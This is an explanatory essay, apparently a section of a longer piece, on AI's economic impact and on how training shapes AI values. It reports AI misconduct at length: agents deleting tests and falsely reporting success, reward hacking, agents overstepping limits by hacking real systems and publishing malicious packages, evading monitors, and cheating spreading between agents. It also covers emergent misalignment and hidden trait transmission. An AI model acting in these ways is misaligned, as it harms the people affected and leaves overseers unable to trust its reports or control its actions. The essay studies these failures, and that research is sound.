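AI can also help customer-support agents without replacing them. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied about 5,000 agents, some of whom got an AI tool that suggested replies. The tool let agents resolve about 14% more problems an hour on average, and beginners gained the most. A company whose agents all improved that much could handle the same number of problems with about 12% fewer agents, or keep them all and answer customers sooner.

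An older case suggests what may happen to people who do lose these jobs. In the 1920s, mechanical exchanges began to replace American telephone operators, most of them young women. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found that later groups of young women did about as well as earlier ones, because the number of other jobs grew. But existing operators were less likely to be working ten years later, and those who still worked tended to have lower-paid jobs.

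None of this is strong evidence of harm from speed. The operators suffered an ordinary kind of loss, in which many people keep working but earn less. Call-centre workers may be in an unusual position because AI is also becoming able to do the sales and office work they would move to next.

### Is "AI is different" a claim that evidence can test?

Some critics complain that people who warn about AI risk dismiss this kind of evidence. Told that electricity took decades to change the economy, they reply that AI is different. Told that Klarna went back to hiring people, they reply that the dangerous systems don't exist yet. They also assume that enough intelligence would remove any obstacle, such as a slow drug trial. The critics add that economists still can't agree how much the internet contributed to growth, even with all the records available, so predictions about a machine with no precedent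 should be much less reliable.

The complaint is fair against anyone who ignores every slow year and counts every breakthrough as confirmation. But past cases are a good guide to a new one only if the same causes are at work. Electricity, television and the telephone could not have taken over human thought in general, so we can learn little from them about a technology that might. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, observes that when machines replaced muscle power, people went on to use their brains, and asks what they would have left if machines replaced brain power too.

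In *AI is not a normal technology* (2026), a blogger who writes as theahura describes how this could happen. An AI company could pay enough people to let it record them doing a job, and then train its next model on the recordings. This mechanism is real, and electricity had nothing like it. But it works best when the recordings capture what matters and someone can check the result. Kapoor and colleagues think AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers is pulling further ahead of its performance on open-ended ones. The mechanism is therefore a stronger reason to think AI could eventually do nearly all intellectual work than to expect it to do so in 2027.

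Amodei explains why AI would upset the usual pattern of recovery, in which displaced workers find other work. About 250 years ago, 90% of Americans lived on farms. When machines took over farming, people could move to factories because the machines had replaced only a small part of what humans can do. Within a job, too, gaps in a machine's abilities protect workers, because the people who fill them become far more productive. But AI companies look for these gaps and train the next model to close them.

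Theahura goes further and thinks it almost true by definition that no jobs would remain if AI could do everything better than people. That isn't quite right, because two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as each does what it is relatively best at. Amodei answers that AI might be thousands of times more productive than people, so even a small cost of dealing with them would outweigh the benefit. For example, an hour of human work worth $2 isn't worth buying if arranging and checking it costs $3. People might still prefer a human nurse, or pass laws that reserve some jobs for humans. So the dispute is largely, but not entirely, about whether AI can do everything.

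Evidence could also count against the claim that AI is different, if its supporters say in advance what they expect. Suppose you think it equally likely that AI will soon be able to do all intellectual work and that it won't. If the chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 is 50% on the first view and 5% on the second, its arrival by then should raise your confidence in the first view from 50% to about 91%. If it doesn't arrive, your confidence should fall to about 34%. Lifland and colleagues have named a date close enough for this test to happen soon.

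Narayanan and Kapoor leave less room for such a test when they write that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone doubt their framework. However, they also expect that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, and these predictions could fail. Makrehchi suggests tests of the economy as well as the technology. By his tests, AI resembles earlier revolutions if labour markets, schools and laws adapt within years, but probably doesn't if change overwhelms them within months. He also counts it as a break with the past if AI systems substantially improve their own training without human oversight. METR's estimate is some evidence that AI is improving AI, but people at Anthropic still direct the work.

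The speed at which AI spreads doesn't by itself determine whether its risk is distinctive. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about the labour market of 2035, but that AI could still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did. If AI took 40 years to learn every job instead of four, people would have much more time to adapt, but they would still end up without the new kinds of work that farmers and telephone operators could move into.

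## Where the values of trained AI systems come from

An AI that learned to do every job would do those jobs with whatever values its training had given it. Children get their values from an inherited brain and an upbringing, and even a copy of a human mind would start with a person's values. The AI systems of 2026 get theirs from three kinds of training, which is not how any child acquires values. This difference is the strongest reason to think AI poses a special danger.

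### What each kind of training rewards

A language model is a huge set of adjustable numbers, or weights, which start out random. In pretraining, a program feeds the model human writing, and the model gives each possible next word a probability. The program then nudges every weight in the direction that would have made the actual next word more likely, a method known as gradient descent. The penalty for each word is

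−ln *p*,

where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that really came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if *p* was 50% and 4.6 if it was 1%. Over trillions of words, this rewards knowing how people write, whether those people are kind or cruel. Predicting a murderer's next line in a novel counts for as much as predicting a nurse's. *Desired behaviors*, a study of how ethics entered machine learning, quotes AI researchers who traced alignment problems to this mismatch: predicting web pages is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

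Developers then train the model on feedback. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score *r*, and the usual formula for the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

1/(1 + e^(*r*B − *r*A)),

so a lead of two points means an 88% chance. The developers adjust the language model until its answers score highly. This rewards answers that people approve of, which are usually helpful but may also be flattering. The reward model is only an approximation of human taste, and a language model that trains against it for too long finds its weak spots. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, mention models that learned to use high-scoring words like "wedding" and "family". Researchers limit this by stopping the training early.

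Developers also train the newest models on tasks with an automatic check, such as repairing a program. Training strengthens whatever the model did in the attempts that passed, even if it didn't do the work. A model might fix the fault, or it might delete the test that revealed it. Passing by cheating in this way is called reward hacking. If honest attempts pass 40% of the time and tampering passes 90% of the time when nobody catches it, tampering is rewarded more often unless inspectors catch it in more than about 56% of attempts.

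Children also imitate speech, seek approval and take exams. But a baby cares about food, warmth and faces long before it understands words, and praise works on a child who already wants to be loved. A model is trained on text written by people with these drives, but it starts training with none of them.

### Human drives or alien ones

Hanson expects AIs to end up with roughly human values because companies will fit them into jobs designed for humans. Training on human writing is a further argument for this view, since models absorb a great deal of human culture before companies put them to work.

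Yudkowsky and Soares expect something much stranger. Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* quotes their warning that an AI may act subservient while it is weak and later, if it gains power, invent "its own sucralose version of subservience". Sucralose tastes sweet but doesn't provide the energy that made sweetness worth wanting. In the same way, an AI rewarded for satisfying its users might come to prefer some easily produced substitute for a satisfied user, which might not involve any people.

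In November 2025 the founders of Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate work, replied to Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). The reply discusses six kinds of behaviour that Yudkowsky and Soares offer as signs of alien drives, including a Claude model resorting to blackmail, models cheating on coding tasks, and xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues point out that people do all of these things, and that Hitler was a real person. They think this evidence fits "human drives" better than alien ones.

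They are right that nothing on the list looks alien, but the list does little to distinguish the two theories, because a system trained to reproduce human writing would probably misbehave in human-sounding ways whatever was driving it. Human drives aren't very reassuring either, since they led to the conquest of Mexico.

Barnett and colleagues have a better argument, which is that gradient descent is more like learning within a lifetime than like evolution. Natural selection could shape human wants only through genes, which hold far less information than a brain and nothing that a person learns during life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight directly. Someone raised in a culture that considers lending at interest immoral will very likely consider it immoral too. On this view, AI systems mostly end up with the values they are trained to have.

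The example is less reassuring than it seems. The medieval Church condemned charging interest, but bankers such as the Medici earned it anyway by hiding it in the exchange rates of foreign-currency deals. Their upbringing reliably taught them both what counted as a sin and how to get around the rules. Human learning also builds on drives that came from evolution, so even if gradient descent worked exactly like human learning, the comparison would cover only part of how people come to want things.

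The two sides also disagree about how much a model's good behaviour proves. Yudkowsky and Soares think a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence of its motives, since its makers trained it until it acted friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that you could equally suspect a coworker who brings in homemade cookies of plotting to poison the office. But we know a lot about coworkers in general, and nobody has put this one through millions of trials that rewarded seeming generous. To settle the matter, researchers would have to find out why a model behaves well.

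### A test of motives

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to do part of this. They work at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception. They wanted to know whether a model does what its users and developers want or what it believes the grader (whatever scores its work) will reward.

Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, graders reward a certain style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite style. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are swapped. The "grader gap" is the first copy's rate of using the style minus the second's, so rates of 80% and 30% would give a gap of 50 points. A model that did not favour the graders' preferred style would have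 a gap of zero or less.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to several snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run on tasks, before any safety training. The gap in the grader's favour grew during training, while the model's preferences among other authorities stayed fairly flat. To check the method, they tried it on a model that another laboratory had deliberately trained to cheat. That model's gap on one coding style was 86 points, against 33 for the unmodified version.

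The effect extended to honesty. In one exercise the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then couldn't finish the job without it. Whether the late snapshot kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed graders reward honesty or completion. The early snapshot's behaviour depended much less on that belief.

This result gives Yudkowsky and Soares some support, because the developers wanted a model that solves problems and got one that increasingly tracked how it would be graded. But students who cram for an exam often learn what the examiner likes, and an engineer who knew how the training worked could have predicted something similar. It would be more worrying if the tendency survived safety training, which the experiment on o3 left out.

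### What models answer on value surveys

Researchers have also given models the survey questions they ask people. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of five GPT models with national surveys. The answers of all five were close to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. One likely reason is that much of the models' training text is in English. The people who rate answers during training may also have an influence, if most of them come from rich Western countries.

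Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, ran a far larger comparison. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey, scoring both on Schwartz's ten types of value. The models clustered tightly at or beyond the edge of the human range. On their measure, the two most different countries were 0.484 apart, and most models were further than that from the closest country. About 92% of the squared distance came from a difference in average values. Of the 21 models they described in detail, 11 also gave less varied answers than any country.

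Comparing a model with a country makes the model's values look more alien than they are, because averaging thousands of people smooths out their quirks. A single opinionated person might also be far from every country's average, so it is fairer to compare models with individuals. Zhang and colleagues' map of individuals puts many models just outside the cluster of human respondents, but the technique for drawing such maps distorts distances. The leading commercial models were mostly closest to a type of person who cares a lot about excitement, power and independence. About one respondent in ten fits this type, and such people aren't indifferent to human life.

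A model's answers about its values also reveal little about how it will act. A model trained on most of the internet can give the answers a decent person would give. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had described price-fixing as unethical, but in a simulated business it produced justifications for fixing prices. People also fail to live up to their survey answers, but psychologists have had a century to learn how far to trust those answers. For models, the only dependable way to learn how they act is to observe their behavior.

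### Insecure code and cartoon villains

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that a small amount of extra training could change a model's behaviour far outside the subject of that training (recounted in Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). They trained well-behaved models on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in response to questions unrelated to code. GPT-4o gave such answers in about 20% of samples on eight selected questions, and in 6% on a wider set of 48 that the researchers had fixed beforehand. The effect mostly disappeared when the training data presented the same flawed code as material for a security course.

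This is called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced it at OpenAI by training models on bad advice about health, law, money and other subjects. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The effect also appeared when the only training signal was a score that rewarded wrong answers. A score carries very little information, so the model probably already had a representation of a malicious character that training could activate.

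Wang and colleagues used a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many features, and compared the features before and after the bad training. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", stood out. Strengthening it in a normal GPT-4o made the model malicious, and weakening it in the badly trained models made them behave better. Some models wrote in their reasoning that they were playing a "bad boy".

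These characters appear to come from human writing. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the text that best matched such features in four other models, and kept finding stories about villains and domination. Training on those documents alone didn't reliably make a model misbehave. Training on the same content rewritten as questions and answers did, perhaps because the model then learned to speak as the villain rather than just read about one.

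The explanation that a model infers bad intentions from bad code is incomplete and may hold only for some models. Nadaf prevented the misbehaviour in one mid-sized model by blocking the relevant activity throughout the bad training, which cut malicious answers from 27.7% to zero. But the same model's ordinary answers didn't show the difference between insecure code and the security-course version. The security-course versions were, if anything, slightly worse, at 4.5% to 8.0% against 1.8% to 5.2%.

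Barnett and colleagues could fairly cite these villains as more evidence for human drives. But a teenager who learns to write sloppy code doesn't start admiring tyrants. People do sometimes take on a whole new character, for instance after joining a gang or a cult, but that usually takes months and a lot of time with other members. The models changed after a few thousand examples on one subject. Their values seem to come from human material but to be much less stable than a person's. This distinguishes them from human successors, even if they have no alien goals.

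Everyday training seems to produce milder versions of the problem. When Wang and colleagues trained a model in a way that led it to cheat on real coding tasks, they saw more deception and more attempts to undermine oversight, but no general malice.

### Reckless agents

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. Each model was doing a security exercise that involved finding a secret on a fictional target. Each was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

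The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. The model was trying to publish software on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programs get their components, and needed an email address to register. It looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, failed, and then found a free disposable email service. It published three versions of a malicious package, which 15 outside systems installed. One of those systems leaked a password, and the model used it to get into a security company's database.

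Throughout, the model wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic first took this at face value and later decided that the reasoning was biased. When researchers restarted the model from points midway through the incident and changed the evidence to make it more obvious that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but carried on much as before, and stopped only when the proof was unmistakable. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the history were much more likely to recognise that a system was real.

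Two other models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but concluded that the exercise covered it because the company had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model mistook its environment for a replica of the entire internet, and stopped its attack as soon as it found the error. But when Anthropic reran that case, the model usually kept attacking.

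Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task in any of these cases, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide evidence. It searched about 481 million other transcripts and found nothing similar or worse. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

A human employee could have made the Opus mistake. In 2019 two security testers working for Iowa's state courts broke into a county courthouse at night, and the sheriff arrested them because the county didn't accept that the state could authorise the break-in. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. People also talk themselves into believing whatever lets them finish a job. But a human who noticed strangers installing their malware would have had to consider the risk of prison, and would probably have had a colleague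 to ask. They would also have stopped to sleep during a run of 10 to 34 hours.

### How often agents cheat

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 25 scenarios in 11 settings (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

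| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The estimates are rough. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5, also 4.1%, has a range from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be chance, and all these models were trained in broadly the same ways. That suggests the way AI systems get their values doesn't make cheating inevitable. It depends a lot on how carefully the developer designs the tasks and checks. This evidence is weaker because models often suspect that they are being tested, so a low score may partly reflect good behaviour under observation.

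In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study for the research organisation Transluce, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Severe cases of overstating success and of evading monitoring each appeared in around 2% of sessions. One agent deleted a test it couldn't convert to a new format, then reported with a green tick that it had converted the tests.

Managers will recognise this problem. In 2016 regulators fined the American bank Wells Fargo because employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened perhaps two million accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The bank had dismissed about 5,300 people over it. Like the agents, these employees were responding to a measure that rewarded the wrong thing.

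Most of the bank's staff presumably knew that what they were doing was wrong, but it's less clear that the models do. Britain's AI Security Institute counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. All five leading models it tested on security tasks cheated, as The Next Web reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When testers asked afterwards, the models said less than half the time that what they had done was wrong. They may not have understood the rule, or they may have been making excuses, and we can't tell which from their answers alone.

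In most of these cases, a hurried employee would sometimes do the same. This supports Hanson, because organisations already manage workers who cut corners through audits, separation of duties and dismissal. But these methods depend on most of the workforce not cutting the same corner at the same time, and on auditors being at least as hard to fool as the workers.

### Wolves, dogs and selection

Training shapes AI systems, and so do people's choices about which ones to keep and develop. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that natural selection favours selfish AIs. Evolution needs only variation, inheritance, and differences in how well the variants spread, and AI systems meet all three conditions. He expects competing companies and armies to adopt whatever works best and supervise it less and less, so systems that deceive people and gather power will spread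 at the expense of those that don't.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry, quoted in a comment on *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, answers that dogs meet the same three conditions. Breeders decide which dogs have puppies, and a dog that attacks people usually has none, so dogs evolved to be gentle. Boudry considers an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated because most choose their own mates. By this test, AI systems are still domesticated, since people decide which models to build and release, and customers and regulators penalize dangerous ones.

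Boudry is right that selection doesn't have to produce selfishness. However, breeders get what they select for, which may not be good for anyone. Pugs have trouble breathing because people liked flat faces. If companies keep the models that hold users' attention longest, they may breed a very friendly system that wastes people's lives. The competition between companies that Hendrycks describes therefore influences what the breeders select for, even if they stay in control.

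Domestication also works only on what the breeder can detect. A dog can't behave gently for years while waiting for the breeder to retire. Clymer and colleagues consider whether repeated correction of AI systems might leave behind exactly the faults that nobody can see. As a simple illustration, suppose 1% of well-behaved agents go wrong in each round, and inspectors find and replace 95% of these. The 5% they miss stay for good. After *n* rounds the hidden share is

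1 − 0.9995ⁿ,

which is about 5% after 100 rounds and 39% after 1,000.

In Clymer and colleagues' own simulation of 10,000 agents, the process slowed. Agents prone to going wrong were caught early, so those that remained were increasingly stable. Clymer and colleagues think the worry is probably false for current systems. Most misbehaviour they have seen resembles that of a character from human writing, or is a habit that training directly rewarded. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had no training in harmlessness or honesty, still mostly reasoned in a benign way. They leave open whether this will hold for more capable systems that can hide their faults better.

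The comparison with dogs would fail if AI systems, rather than people, chose their successors. They would then be feral by Boudry's definition.

### One model, many copies

A company can run millions of copies of one model, so any fault in the model is present in every copy. Suppose 1,000 human guards are ordered to join a coup, and each has an independent 1% chance of obeying. About ten will obey, and the other 990 can stop them. If the guards are instead copies of one model that always react alike, the average number who obey is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that none obeys and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do, which would leave no guards to stop the coup.

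Faults can also spread between agents that work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated too. Most copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected, so catching the first offender didn't protect the group. On new problems, 70% of agents that had seen a successful cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. People copy cheats too, but one example rarely leads almost everyone in an honest office to cheat.

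AI systems may also acquire values from training data that looks harmless. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment with a GPT-4.1 model that had become malicious after training on insecure code. Researchers had it produce lists of numbers and removed any with sinister associations, such as 666. A second model trained on the remaining lists could still become malicious. Developers often train new models on the output of old ones, so they could pass on a fault without noticing.

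Using one model to watch another doesn't fully solve this. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they treated the model's talk of a simulation as true.

But developers can correct a model in ways that no parent could correct a child. They can save it before a risky stage of training and restore the saved version if the result is bad. They can rerun the same decision hundreds of times with one detail changed, as Anthropic did. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 examples of good behaviour were enough to undo the damage from training on insecure code. A company can also give every user of its own service the repaired version at once, whereas a society has to persuade its citizens to change their habits one at a time.

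Barnett and colleagues rely on this kind of correction. From GPT-1 to GPT-5, they say, models became far more controllable because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only while an AI is too weak to resist, and that whatever people have learned by then must work the first time on an AI that can. Barnett and colleagues see no sharp line between AIs that are too weak to resist and AIs that can. Their example is Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't conquer the world. They expect AI systems to spend a long time in that middle range, where people can still notice problems and respond.

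A long middle period would help a great deal, but only with faults that people can find and remove. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal that Mythos 5 would behave as it did. Nadaf's method of preventing malice also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, and three attempts to remove the tendency from the weights afterwards failed. Højmark and colleagues add that punishing bad behaviour may only teach a model what the grader checks for. Anyone who downloads an open model can also retrain it to behave worse.
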